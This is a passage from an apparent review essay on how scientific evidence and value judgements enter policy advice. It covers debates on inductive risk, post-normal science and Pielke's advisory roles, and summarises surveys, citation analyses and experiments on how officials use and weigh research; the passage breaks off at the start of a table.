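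Douglas allows values an indirect role, in which they affect how much evidence a scientist demands given the consequences of a mistake, but not a direct role, in which they serve as evidence. A pathologist who sees a tumour because he wants dioxin banned breaks this rule. The distinction is reasonable but hard to enforce, because someone who reads only the final tumour count cannot tell whether a pathologist was being cautious about public health or seeing what he hoped to see.

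*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) raises a different objection, that the ideal defeats itself because somebody can almost always make a reasonable technical case for collecting better data or considering another explanation. A company with enough money can find a qualified expert to make that case. If politicians have to wait for the scientists to finish, the company can postpone a decision for years. The risk of delay is a good reason for somebody to decide when the evidence is sufficient, but it does not show that scientists should make that decision.

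### Leaving the threshold to others

Jeffrey accepted much of Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The batch may be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe will mislead either the doctor or the vet. If the scientist gives both of them the probability instead, each can apply the threshold that suits their patients. Similarly, the committee could report a probability of 0.2 and let the minister weigh the consequences.

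Rudner had expected this reply. He wrote that anyone who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.2, and so has made the same kind of value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he conceded that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that its difficulties might be fatal.

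Betz offers a defence that does not depend on probabilities. Advisers can give a range, say that an outcome is possible or that they cannot rule it out, or state a result that holds only under a named assumption. They can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as facts that policymakers already take for granted, such as the toxicity of plutonium. Betz cites the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which lists six states of knowledge. These range from barely understanding a process, which scientists should acknowledge, to being able to give a full probability distribution. Authors who cannot defend a numerical range can give an order of magnitude instead.

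Douglas had anticipated this kind of defence in a 2009 book, which Betz quotes. She argued that scientists still have to judge whether their statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this is a moral judgement too. Betz answers that a carefully hedged statement can be so unlikely to be wrong that the remaining doubt makes no difference to any decision.

Betz seems right that such statements exist, but they may not be much use. "The lining may or may not harm infants" is almost certainly true, but the minister learns nothing new from it. Carrier raises this problem for climate policy, where he thinks practically certain knowledge alone is not enough to work out the right mix of emissions cuts, adaptation and climate engineering.

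He also doubts that advisers could hedge every choice behind a result. A study with ten choices, each between two reasonable methods, could be done in 1,024 ways. A committee could not usefully report them all, and would have to decide which ones the minister sees. Betz admits that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, but thinks they should come as close to the ideal as possible.

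Advisers often cannot choose how to report their results, and Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that this is one of the practical reasons they have to make value judgements. If a ministry wants every risk labelled low, medium or high, for instance, a committee has to round a borderline case up or down, and an error in one direction may be much worse than an error in the other.

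The two sides come closest on conditional advice. Carrier suggests that advisers state the value judgement as a separate premise, for example "if you would rather overestimate side effects than underestimate them, then this dose is too high". Advisers can prepare several policy packages based on different values and leave the choice to politicians. Betz considers conditional advice compatible with the value-free ideal, since the scientists do not endorse the premise, and he notes that Douglas recommends it too.

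A dispute between two economists shows how much such a premise can matter. When analysts compare climate spending now with its later benefits, they reduce those benefits by a yearly discount rate. William Nordhaus used 6 per cent and concluded that spending on climate protection now would not pay, while Nicholas Stern used 1.4 per cent and concluded that it would. Preventing a million dollars of damage a century from now is worth about 2,900 dollars today at 6 per cent and about 249,000 at 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus had taken his rate from current interest rates, which made it look like a fact, but Stern objected that the rate determined how present and future generations would share the burden. Nordhaus then changed his model so that users could set the rate themselves.

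Conditional advice therefore works only if someone notices the value judgement. Nordhaus's model became more open after an expert with different values criticised it, which suggests it matters who reviews advice.

### Post-normal science

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz would let many more people review scientific advice. *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1993) addresses issues on which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They call the science suited to such issues post-normal, in contrast to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions.

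Funtowicz and Ravetz place problems on a diagram whose two axes are uncertainty about the system and the stakes of the decision. If both are low, the standard routines of applied science are enough. Problems in the middle need the judgement of a skilled professional, such as a surgeon or an engineer. If either is high, the problem is post-normal. Much of the evidence then comes from computer models that nobody can properly test, and some of their inputs may be experts' guesses.

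Funtowicz and Ravetz think that ordinary peer review cannot assure quality under these conditions. They want an "extended peer community", made up of everybody with a stake in the issue, to examine the process, the people and even the purposes behind research as well as its results. In the can-lining case, this community would include parents and canning companies. A parent might ask why the committee never looked at the substitute. A canner might know that cans often sit in hot warehouses, where more of the chemical could get into the food than in a laboratory test.

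The main objection to extended peer communities is that people with a stake in an issue also have a reason to want a particular verdict. Séralini's supporters and the companies that sell genetically modified maize would both belong to the community reviewing his study, and neither would judge neutrally how many rats the study needed. Funtowicz and Ravetz call for mutual respect among different perspectives, but that does not settle what a ministry should do when campaigners and statisticians disagree.

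Later work by supporters makes the idea easier to defend. Van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues (2011) write in *Reflective approaches to uncertainty assessment and communication* that advice under post-normal conditions should be relevant, "scientifically tenable" and robust when society scrutinises it. If scientific tenability is a separate requirement, stakeholders can contribute questions and information, but their approval cannot make a weak study strong. This version is also less radical, and it resembles Cash and colleagues' demand that advice be credible, salient and legitimate.

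### Co-production

Sheila Jasanoff, who described the pressures on regulators' scientists in her account of regulatory science, later questioned whether science and politics are separate to begin with. In *States of Knowledge*, Jasanoff (2004) uses the term "co-production" to mean that the ways people know the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". Scientific knowledge depends on institutions, habits and laws, which in turn depend on scientific knowledge. She rejects both the view that science simply mirrors nature and the view that it merely reflects political interests. Other writers also use "co-production" more narrowly, for projects that researchers and officials carry out together.

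Carrier gives an example that fits this idea, although he uses it to argue something else. Between about 1970 and 2000, most researchers on the menopause treated a lack of oestrogen as an illness, partly because they associated femininity with fertility. They judged treatments by their effect on hormones, which favoured hormone replacement. People saw this research differently once they began to regard the menopause as a normal transition like puberty. A referee in 1980 could have checked all the statistics in a hormone trial without questioning whether the women in it were ill.

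If Jasanoff is right, nobody judges advice from a neutral position outside society. A review of a food safety authority should then consider both whether its answers are correct and how it came to decide what counts as a scientific question. EU legislators, for example, drew the line between risk assessment and risk management after a series of scandals.

Critics usually complain that co-production explains too much and offers too few recommendations. Jasanoff calls it an "idiom", a way of interpreting events, and says it should not be presented as a full theory with predictive power. It does not help a minister choose between two conflicting reports. A shared history also does not make it impossible to distinguish facts from values now. Politics influenced which questions researchers asked about the menopause, but they can still use a trial to find out whether a hormone relieves a symptom.

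### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke's issue advocate and honest broker are two of four roles that combine views about science with views about democracy. According to a review of his book in American Scientist, one view of democracy, which Pielke names after James Madison, is that interest groups compete and scientists join in like everybody else. In the other, named after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts help decision-makers understand their options. The economist David Pannell's blog, Pannell Discussions, summarises what people in each role do, which suggests who is in a position to judge them.

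| Role | What the scientist does | Who could judge the work |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Makes findings available and takes no interest in their use | Other scientists |
| Science arbiter | Answers officials' factual questions and recommends nothing | Other scientists, for accuracy, and the officials who asked |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one policy over the others | Political opponents and voters, as with any other advocate |
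| Honest broker | Sets out the options and what the evidence implies for each | Anyone who might notice that an option is missing |

All four roles are legitimate if people are open about which they are playing. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, adds the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a political preference as pure science, and says this practice gives scientific advocates a bad name. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that his book accuses the IPCC of it. Inductive risk makes the charge hard to judge. A pathologist who classes borderline slides as cancer may be influencing policy without realising it, and might sincerely claim to be a science arbiter.

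The main objection to the honest broker is that choosing which options to list also involves values. Nobody can list every policy, so the broker must decide which ones deserve the minister's attention. A committee that offers a choice between keeping the limit and banning the lining has already ruled out a warning label. The reviewer in American Scientist suggests that "guided democracy" would be a better name for Schattschneider's view, since the expert shapes the choices that others make. A committee whose members disagree politically would reduce this problem, as would letting outsiders propose options, but somebody would still have to keep the list short.

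### What argument can settle

The threshold rule shows that evidence alone cannot determine a decision, because a probability of 0.2 justifies a ban at one set of costs and not at another. An adviser who says that the science requires a ban has therefore made a judgement about costs. The rule also partly supports the defenders of separation, because the probability and the costs are separate inputs that different people can supply. However, Douglas's slides show that judgements about costs can also affect the probability. Advisers can disclose many of these judgements and test how much they matter, but probably not all of them, so separation is a matter of degree.

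Other parts of the dispute depend on how people behave. Critics of the value-free ideal say officials ignore heavily hedged advice or make worse decisions because of it. Betz points out that they offer no detailed evidence for this, and he agrees that somebody should investigate. Carrier believes advisers who refrain from value judgements could earn more trust, which a survey or an experiment could test. Researchers could also compare ordinary and extended peer review to see which finds more real errors and which lets more interested parties influence the result. Even Rudner, whose case rested on logic, wrote that whether working scientists actually make these value judgements "cannot be settled from the armchair".

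## What officials report and what policy documents cite

Researchers have mostly studied the use of science by asking officials or by counting the scientific papers that policy documents cite. The two methods give different impressions of how much technical quality matters.

### Rating real studies

Most surveys ask officials about research in general. Carol Weiss, the sociologist who described the many meanings of "use", and Michael Bucuvalas gave decision makers actual research to judge. *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980) reports the results. The 155 participants held decision-making jobs in American mental health services, in government agencies and treatment facilities. The researchers condensed each of 50 studies funded by the National Institute of Mental Health into a two-page summary of its question, methods, findings and implications. They tried to match the summaries to people's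 jobs, so that an official responsible for alcoholism would read about alcoholism.

Participants rated the studies on characteristics such as their methods, their fit with the political mood and how clearly they pointed to a next step. They also said how likely they would be to rely on the findings if the issue came up. The team wanted to measure potential use and did not ask about actual use, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, the notes of a class where Weiss was the guest speaker.

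Weiss and Bucuvalas found that the ratings fell into five groups:

- **Relevance:** the topic matches the person's responsibilities.
- **Research quality:** the methods seem scientifically sound.
- **Conformity to expectations:** the results fit what the person already knows and believes.
- **Action orientation:** the study shows how to make a feasible change.
- **Challenge to the status quo:** the study questions current thinking or practice.

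All five factors made people more willing to rely on a study. Research quality had an effect of its own, although Weiss had expected it to matter only a little and agreement with people's beliefs to matter a great deal. Weiss was especially surprised that people favoured studies that challenged their agency's policy.

Weiss and Bucuvalas concluded that decision makers apply two tests once a study is relevant to their work. In the truth test, they judge whether they can trust the study, based on the quality of the research and whether the results match their expectations. Quality matters more when the results are surprising. An official who already believes that small group homes help patients may accept a weak study that supports this belief, but look hard at the sample size of a study that finds the homes do harm.

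The utility test is whether a study gives any direction, either through practical instructions (action orientation) or through a new perspective (challenge to the status quo). The two can substitute for each other, and each adds most when the other is missing. A report can therefore be useful because it explains how to change a clinic's staffing or because it persuades the clinic's director that the whole programme rests on a mistake.

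Some of the truth test is sound reasoning, though it may look like prejudice. Suppose an official will rely on a claim once its probability reaches 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the official starts at 0.7, the odds are already about 2.3 to 1, and a result is enough if it is about 1.7 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. If the official starts at 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4, and the result has to be 16 times as likely, which only a strong study could provide. The reasoning goes wrong when the starting probability reflects what the official would like to be true.

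The study has two main weaknesses. Participants judged quality from a two-page summary, so "research quality" here means apparent quality, and a well-written summary of a flawed study could have scored highly. People may also say they would rely on a challenging study but not do so in practice. According to the class notes, challenging research appealed to people as a way to rethink, since they wanted time and consultation before doing anything differently. This is closer to conceptual than to instrumental use.

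Weiss later studied a case that shows how long it can take to move from rethinking to action. DARE was a drug education programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren for an hour a week. At its height, between 60 and 80 per cent of school districts ran it. Evaluations that randomly assigned pupils or schools then found that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Weiss's team interviewed the people who chose drug programmes in four districts in each of four states with such evaluations.

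Some districts had kept DARE because children got to know a police officer and because the police and the schools had begun to talk to each other. They had never expected an hour a week to change how teenagers behaved years later. Others kept it because they trusted their own impression that it worked locally. Many districts had cut back or dropped the programme by the time of the interviews, about eight years after the first negative evaluation, but by then teenage drug use also seemed less of a crisis. The evaluations were technically strong and challenged the status quo as directly as research can, but they measured an outcome that some districts did not much care about.

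### Two communities

Nathan Caplan offered the best-known explanation of why officials ignore research. In 1973 and 1974, he and his colleagues interviewed 204 senior officials in the executive branch of the US government and collected 575 examples of officials using social science. In *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization* (1979), he argued that social scientists and policymakers live in separate worlds, with different values, rewards and languages. A researcher can spend four years on a careful article and still benefit if other researchers admire it, but an official benefits from having a workable answer before the budget closes.

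According to Caplan, officials were most likely to use findings when they valued scientific as well as political considerations, when the issue was well defined and called for research, and when someone who understood both science and policy connected the two. The findings also had to seem objective, be politically feasible and not contradict intuition. In this list, as in the truth test, technical quality matters only as one way in which findings become believable.

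The 575 examples, almost three for each official, make it hard to argue that government ignored social science. But the officials supplied the examples themselves, so they could have left out research that influenced them without their noticing, and included reports they had but didn't use.

Weiss's mental health project also produced evidence against the idea of two communities. The team had interviewed 100 social scientists as well as the 155 decision makers, and Weiss and Weiss (1981) compared their answers in *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research*. The two groups judged research in much the same ways, although the social scientists had expected the decision makers to judge it differently.

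This result counts against the part of Caplan's account that concerns values and language, and it suggests that researchers may exaggerate how differently officials think. It does not refute the account entirely, because two groups can agree about what makes a study useful and still have different reasons to produce one. A professor may know that a ministry needs a short answer by March and still write the long article that leads to promotion.

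*Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, a much later study of Australian officials, combined a survey with interviews and also concluded that the results seriously challenge the two-communities account. Many of the officials did not value academic research very highly, as Caplan would have predicted. But a single divide between government and universities cannot explain why some officials in a government value research and others do not. The overall answers resembled those from earlier surveys in Canada, the United States and Britain.

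### What predicts use in surveys

Réjean Landry, Moktar Lamari and Nabil Amara tried to explain such differences with statistics. For *The Extent and Determinants of the Utilization of University Research in Government Agencies* (2003), they surveyed 833 officials in Canadian government agencies. They treated use as a ladder with six rungs:

1. **Reception:** relevant university research reached the official.
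2. **Cognition:** the official read and understood it.
3. **Discussion:** the official took part in meetings about it.
4. **Reference:** the official cited it in a document.
5. **Adoption:** the official tried to get others to act on it.
6. **Influence:** it affected a decision in the official's unit.

Officials' use of research varied widely between policy fields. They made more use of it when they put effort into obtaining it, had links with researchers, received research adapted to their needs and worked in a receptive organisation. The characteristics of the research did not explain how much officials used it, nor did researchers' intention to advance scholarship or to serve users.

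That seems to contradict Weiss and Bucuvalas, who found that research quality mattered. The designs of the two studies explain much of the difference. Weiss and Bucuvalas gave every participant a summary on a suitable topic, so lack of access could not prevent its use, and they could compare strong studies with weak ones. The Canadian officials answered questions about the university research they came across in general. Their answers can show that some officials have better access than others, but not whether an official treated a good study differently from a bad one.

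The ladder also combines different kinds of use in one score. *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (Amara, Ouimet and Landry, 2004) separated them, again using a survey of 833 officials, and found that all three played a significant role in government agencies at the same time. An official who reports a high level of "use" may therefore mean that research changed a decision, changed how they thought about an issue, or was cited to support an existing position.

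The finding about links with researchers does not establish cause, a weakness most surveys share. Officials who like research may seek out researchers, in which case arranging more meetings would not lead other officials to read it. *Correlates of consulting research evidence among policy analysts in government ministries* (Ouimet, Bédard and colleagues, 2010), a survey in Quebec, found that direct contact with academics was among the strongest correlates of consulting academic work. But it was only slightly stronger than others, such as access to electronic databases of research and the type of training an analyst had. Consulting a paper is also only the second rung of the ladder.

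### Barriers to using evidence

By 2012 there were enough of these studies to compare their findings. In *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*, Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014) found 145 studies published since 2000, mostly about health and from more than 59 countries. They recorded the factors reported in each study as helping or hindering the use of evidence.

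| Factor | Studies naming it as a barrier | Studies naming it as a help |
|---|---|---|
| Access to research and its dissemination | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance or reliability of findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing or opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 26 | 22 |
| Costs | 25 | 11 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |
| Relationships with policymakers | 8 | 39 |

In their review, Oliver and colleagues counted how many studies mentioned each factor. These counts do not show that access, timing and relationships matter more than quality, although people often cite the review as proof that they do. Officials could mention a small nuisance far more often than something decisive, and Oliver and colleagues warn that nobody can say how much difference each factor makes without more research.

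The second row has a further problem, because it combines clarity, relevance and reliability in one category. Reliability is part of technical quality, while clarity and relevance are part of usability. An official's complaint that a study was irrelevant and another's that it was wrong were counted in the same total. Readers therefore cannot use the most comprehensive review of the subject to separate the two standards that matter most here.

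The underlying studies also relied heavily on opinion. Of the 145, 109 reported people's perceptions, while only 14 offered documentary proof of how officials had used evidence and 11 reported direct observation. Many of the perceptions came from researchers, who often outnumbered the officials in studies that included both. A researcher whose report went unread has a reason to blame poor dissemination rather than the report. Officials also have reasons to be guarded, since saying that they had no time is easier than admitting that they ignored evidence, which could look bad in an audit.

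Oliver and colleagues were suspicious of how similar the reported obstacles were across studies, since a health ministry in a poor country would presumably face different obstacles from a criminal justice agency in a rich one. They suggest that researchers may have found the same things because they used the same methods.

Officials have not always given consistent answers over time. An earlier review of 24 studies, which Oliver and colleagues updated, listed confirmation of existing policy among the main factors that helped officials use research, whereas the decision makers Weiss studied had favoured research that challenged existing policy. Both findings may be right if officials learn most from research that challenges policy but find it easiest to act on research that confirms it.

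### Which papers policy documents cite

Citation records do not depend on what officials remember or are willing to admit. Overton, a commercial database, collects policy documents from governments, international organisations and think tanks and identifies the scientific papers in their references. Researchers can link those papers to a second database, Dimensions, to see how often other scientists cited them.

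*Coevolution of policy and science during the pandemic* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) examined the science cited in policy documents about Covid-19 from the first months of 2020. These documents drew heavily on recent, peer-reviewed papers that scientists were also citing often. Policymakers had apparently found the work that scientists thought important, although the papers were only weeks old. Policy documents that cited science also received more citations from other policy documents.

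Intergovernmental organisations such as the World Health Organization, however, did most of the citing. National governments cited much less science directly and tended to receive it through those organisations. If a health ministry bases its rules on World Health Organization guidance and cites only that guidance, a count of its direct citations to scientific papers will be zero, even though the guidance may rest on dozens of them.

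The pandemic was also an unusual test because scientists all over the world had turned to the questions that governments were asking, and publishers released results quickly. Far more research than usual was relevant and on time, so policymakers could be selective. An official responsible for rural bus services seldom has so much useful research to choose from.

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, covered a longer period and a wider range of topics. They examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from US congressional committees, going back to 1995, and 191,118 documents from 121 American think tanks with a clear political leaning. Together these contained about 424,000 references to scientific papers. The share of documents that cited any science rose from less than 20 per cent in 1995 to more than 35 per cent in 2020.

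They also measured how many of the cited papers were hits, meaning papers among the 5 per cent most cited by other scientists in their field and year. Hits made up 48 per cent of the papers cited only by Democratic-controlled committees and 44 per cent of those cited only by Republican-controlled committees. For think tanks, the figures were 44 per cent on the left and 38 per cent on the right. Every group cited hits at about eight to ten times the 5 per cent rate expected in a random selection of papers. At most 3.4 per cent of the papers in any group were preprints that had not passed peer review.

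Scientific citations are an imperfect measure of technical quality. Scientists cite papers for being original, famous or convenient as well as for being sound, and they sometimes cite a paper to criticise it. A mention in Congress may also lead other scientists to notice a paper and cite it. So the figures show that policy documents favour prominent research, which is probably better on average than obscure research but need not be.

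### Differences between the parties

Furnas and colleagues mainly aimed to compare the two American parties. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

Committees deal with different subjects, so Furnas and colleagues also followed the same committees as control of Congress changed. A committee that went from Republican to Democratic control cited science 196 more times on average in the following two-year term. The researchers found no such rise in the terms before a switch, which makes it less likely that citations were already increasing for some other reason.

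The parties also cited different papers, with only 5 to 6 per cent appearing in documents from both sides. Much of this low overlap is unavoidable, because most papers were cited only once. Furnas and colleagues therefore looked at papers cited at least twice and calculated how many both sides would have cited if party made no difference. In Congress, 31 per cent of these papers were cited by both sides, against an expected 59 per cent. Among think tanks, the figures were 21 and 51 per cent.

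The gap persisted when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles, so a difference in the problems the parties work on does not seem to fully explain it. They describe two papers on the minimum wage, one by the left-of-centre Urban Institute and the other by the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute. The Urban Institute cited several studies of who gains and who loses from a higher minimum wage, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only studies of its effect on jobs. Together they cited 62 scientific papers, only one of which appeared in both.

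This resembles what Parkhurst calls issue bias. Both think tanks could have cited only excellent studies and still given readers a one-sided view, because each chose research about the consequence it cared about. Checking the technical quality of each reference would not have revealed this.

Trust may explain some of the gap. Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around American government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and judges. Among Democrats, 96 per cent trusted scientists at least partly to create unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 per cent of Republicans. Forty-four per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans trusted them completely. When asked about the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, 61 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans called them very trustworthy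 on public policy. The Democrats and Republicans surveyed both trusted scientists more than their own party's voters did.

These answers fit Cash and colleagues' claim that credibility depends on the audience, since everyone was judging the same academies. They do not show that distrust causes people to cite less science. Scientists in the United States are mostly Democrats, as Furnas and colleagues point out, and may choose topics that interest Democratic politicians. Republicans would then have less research to cite, however much they trusted it.

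In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) examined nearly 200,000 papers cited in congressional and think tank documents. Both parties had cited 6.7 per cent of them, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*. In an interview for Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas said the parties cite some of the same economists on tax, despite having different goals, but overlap little on race, gender, the family or climate.

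### What a citation records

A citation in a congressional document does not necessarily mean that a politician has read the paper. Most of the documents are transcripts of hearings and written statements by witnesses, so a professor who testifies may account for dozens of references. Even when the committee itself cites a paper, the purpose is unclear. Weiss, who also studied Congress, found that politicians most often used research to support a position they already held. They read for about ten minutes a day, usually press items their staff had selected. One person the team interviewed in Congress chose research by its author and publisher, and ignored sources she considered too liberal.

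Symbolic use alone could produce the high share of hits. Someone trying to win an argument has good reason to cite a famous paper from a leading journal, because opponents will find it harder to dismiss. Such a citation would be evidence that technical reputation is valuable in political debate, but not that the paper affected anyone's decision. Furnas and colleagues accept that they cannot separate substantive from strategic citations in their data.

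Research can also be used without being cited. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a research-backed curriculum without knowing that the research exists. A survey would also miss this use, since nobody in the district could report it. A citation count covers only the fourth rung of the Canadian ladder of use. It leaves out an official who read a study and changed a rule without citing it, but counts one who copied a reference from another report.

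### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Officials and researchers mostly name access, timing, relevance and relationships when they explain what determines whether policymakers use research. Policy documents, however, cite papers that scientists rate highly. Both findings could be accurate, even though they seem to conflict on whether technical quality matters.

Suppose a ministry makes 100 decisions in a year. In 70 of them, no relevant research reaches the staff in time. In the other 30, the staff find ten studies and cite the most respected one. If an interviewer asks why the ministry doesn't use more research, the staff will truthfully give access and timing as the reasons. Someone who counts citations will see only the 30 decisions and find that the ministry cites excellent papers. The staff choose between studies by scientific reputation, but only when they have research they can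 use.

Weiss and Bucuvalas's results are consistent with this. Their participants already had relevant summaries, which put them in the same position as the staff in the 30 decisions, and quality then made a difference.

Officials may instead cite prominent papers because those are the easiest to find. Journalists write about them, witnesses mention them and search engines rank them highly. In that case, officials would be no more likely to cite an excellent obscure study than a poor obscure one, and the high share of hits would be little evidence that they can recognise good research or care about it.

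Papers cited in congressional documents were about eight years old on average, so few of them can have appeared just as a decision was due. This also casts doubt on a simple reading of the complaint about timing, because advice can be timely without relying on new research. Somebody has to know about the old paper at the right moment and explain what it implies. Gluckman and colleagues call this work brokerage.

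Existing surveys and citation counts cannot show which explanation is right, because quality, fame and ease of access are usually correlated. To separate them, researchers would have to give similar officials evidence that differs in quality but is equally easy to obtain, and see what the officials do with it.

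## Experiments on policymakers' response to evidence

An experiment can separate the effect of a study's quality from the effects of its fame and ease of access, because the researchers decide what each official sees. They can randomly assign each official a description of either a study of 5,000 people or an otherwise identical study of 20 people, then compare the responses.

Experiments can show whether officials recognise the quality of evidence, value it or act on it. Officials recognise quality if better evidence changes their beliefs more than weaker evidence does. They value it if they choose the better evidence or give something up to get it. They act on it if better evidence leads them to a different decision. An official who knows that a study of 20 people proves little may still see no point in reading a larger one, and an official who does read it may be unable to change the decision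 because of a fixed budget.

### Recognising better evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, 764 officials recruited at conferences, about half of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Most then saw the result of a real trial and could revise their guess. The trials came from Jamaica (130 participants), Michigan (123), Colombia (1,420) and the United States as a whole (4,667), and the officials knew each trial's location and size.

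On average, the officials gave the trial about a third of the weight and their original guess the other two thirds. They gave larger trials more weight, but probably not enough. Under simple assumptions, the ratio of the weight on a trial to the weight on one's earlier opinion should rise in proportion to the trial's size. The Colombian trial was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, so this ratio should have been 10.9 times as high, but it was only 1.8 times as high. The national American trial was 38 times as large as the one in Michigan, and its ratio was 5.4 times as high. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether the officials trusted the large trials too little or the small ones too much.

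Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked more closely at uncertainty. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, mostly at workshops and the banks' headquarters. Only about a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants considered an imaginary programme to raise school enrolment and assigned probabilities to its possible effects, which showed what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw two invented results. The researchers randomly set these to be better or worse than each person had expected, and randomly gave them narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. A wide interval means that the study's estimate is imprecise and deserves less weight.

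Participants paid too little attention to the intervals, and they changed their minds more for good news than for bad. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than someone with the same initial beliefs who updated them correctly. Participants also became too confident. The range in which they were 95 per cent sure the true effect lay was 31 per cent narrower than it should have been. For example, if the right range was 2 to 6 percentage points, theirs would be about 2.6 to 5.4.

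Vivalt and Coville did not find that policymakers were significantly more biased than researchers, but with only about 84 policymakers in the sample, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes.

Presentation is part of the problem, because participants responded better to sample sizes than to confidence intervals containing the same information. Vivalt and Coville note that other teams have had some success with training in statistics and with decision aids.

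The Brazilian experiment did not show the same preference for good news. Hjort and colleagues also looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what one already believes, but did not find it.

Political attitudes can stop people from recognising a simple result. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The politicians saw figures on two suppliers of a public service and were asked which had performed better, a question with only one correct answer. For example, a table might show that 160 of 200 parents are satisfied with one school and 210 of 300 with another. The first school has done better, with 80 per cent satisfied against 70 per cent, although its number of satisfied parents is smaller. A politician who dislikes private schools may stop at the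 raw numbers if the first school is private, but work out the percentages if it is public.

The politicians' prior attitudes biased their answers. Those who received more evidence relied on their attitudes more, although Baekgaard and colleagues had expected the opposite. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and largely the same results among ordinary voters. In Christensen and Moynihan (2024), asking politicians to justify their evaluations, which might have encouraged them to take more care, made them rely more on their attitudes and less on the information.

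Better data would not have helped the Danish politicians, because the figures they saw already clearly supported one answer. The results in Brazil may differ because of the subject, since few mayors are known for opposing programmes for young children, whereas political parties disagree over whether services should be public or private.

### Choosing and paying for better evidence

Hjort and colleagues also measured how much the Brazilian officials wanted to see the trials' results. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could offer some of them for a trial's result. A number of tickets was then drawn at random. If it was no higher than the offer, the official gave up that number and saw the result, so officials had no reason to understate or exaggerate how much they valued it. Ninety-nine per cent of them offered something, and the average offer was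 45 tickets, worth roughly 36 dollars. The offers may partly reflect politeness towards the researchers.

The officials offered about four tickets more for a large trial than for a small one, a difference of 9 per cent, but gave the large trials 53 per cent more weight when they revised their guesses. If they wanted the results only to make their beliefs more accurate, the two percentages should be about the same. Their offers therefore did not fully reflect the advantage they saw in a large trial. They also offered no more for trials from Colombia and Jamaica than for American ones, although researchers might expect Brazilian mayors to find trials from developing countries more relevant.

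Officials in the United States cared more about where a study took place. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, surveyed 2,079 people in leadership or administrative jobs at state and local education agencies. Each saw five pairs of imaginary studies of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, and chose the study in each pair that would be more useful for a decision in their own area. Nakajima randomly varied six features of the studies and did not reveal their findings.

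Officials were 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study of 2,000 pupils than one of 500, and 14 points more likely to choose a study at ten sites than one at a single site. They also favoured studies from places like their own. A match on whether the area was urban, suburban or rural raised a study's chance of being chosen by 7.9 points. Each percentage point of difference in the share of poor pupils lowered that chance by about 0.3 points, so coming from a much richer or poorer district could count against a study as much as a small sample did.

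The officials did not significantly prefer experiments to observational studies, although American education law ranks experiments as the strongest evidence. This matters because a larger sample cannot correct a misleading comparison. Parents who apply to charter schools may be more ambitious for their children than parents who don't, so their children might have done better at any school. Studying 15,000 pupils instead of 500 would only measure this difference more precisely. When an oversubscribed charter school admits pupils by lottery, researchers can avoid the problem by comparing applicants who won a place with those who lost.

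Some officials may not have understood what a lottery achieves. Officials were 1.3 points more likely to choose the experiment for each extra question they answered correctly on an 11-question test of scientific reasoning. Similarly, in a survey experiment by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, telling officials that a study was a randomised trial made them no more likely to update their beliefs. Officials seem to value signs of quality that they can easily interpret, such as a study's size, and to overlook its design.

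### Recommending a programme

In *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos asked 1,713 employees of American cities and counties to recommend programmes rather than choose the more useful study. In November 2025, each participant saw four tables, each comparing two imaginary programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. The researchers randomly varied 15 facts about each programme and its evaluation. Participants then said which programme, if either, they would recommend for a pilot or for full use.

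| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation, in percentage points |
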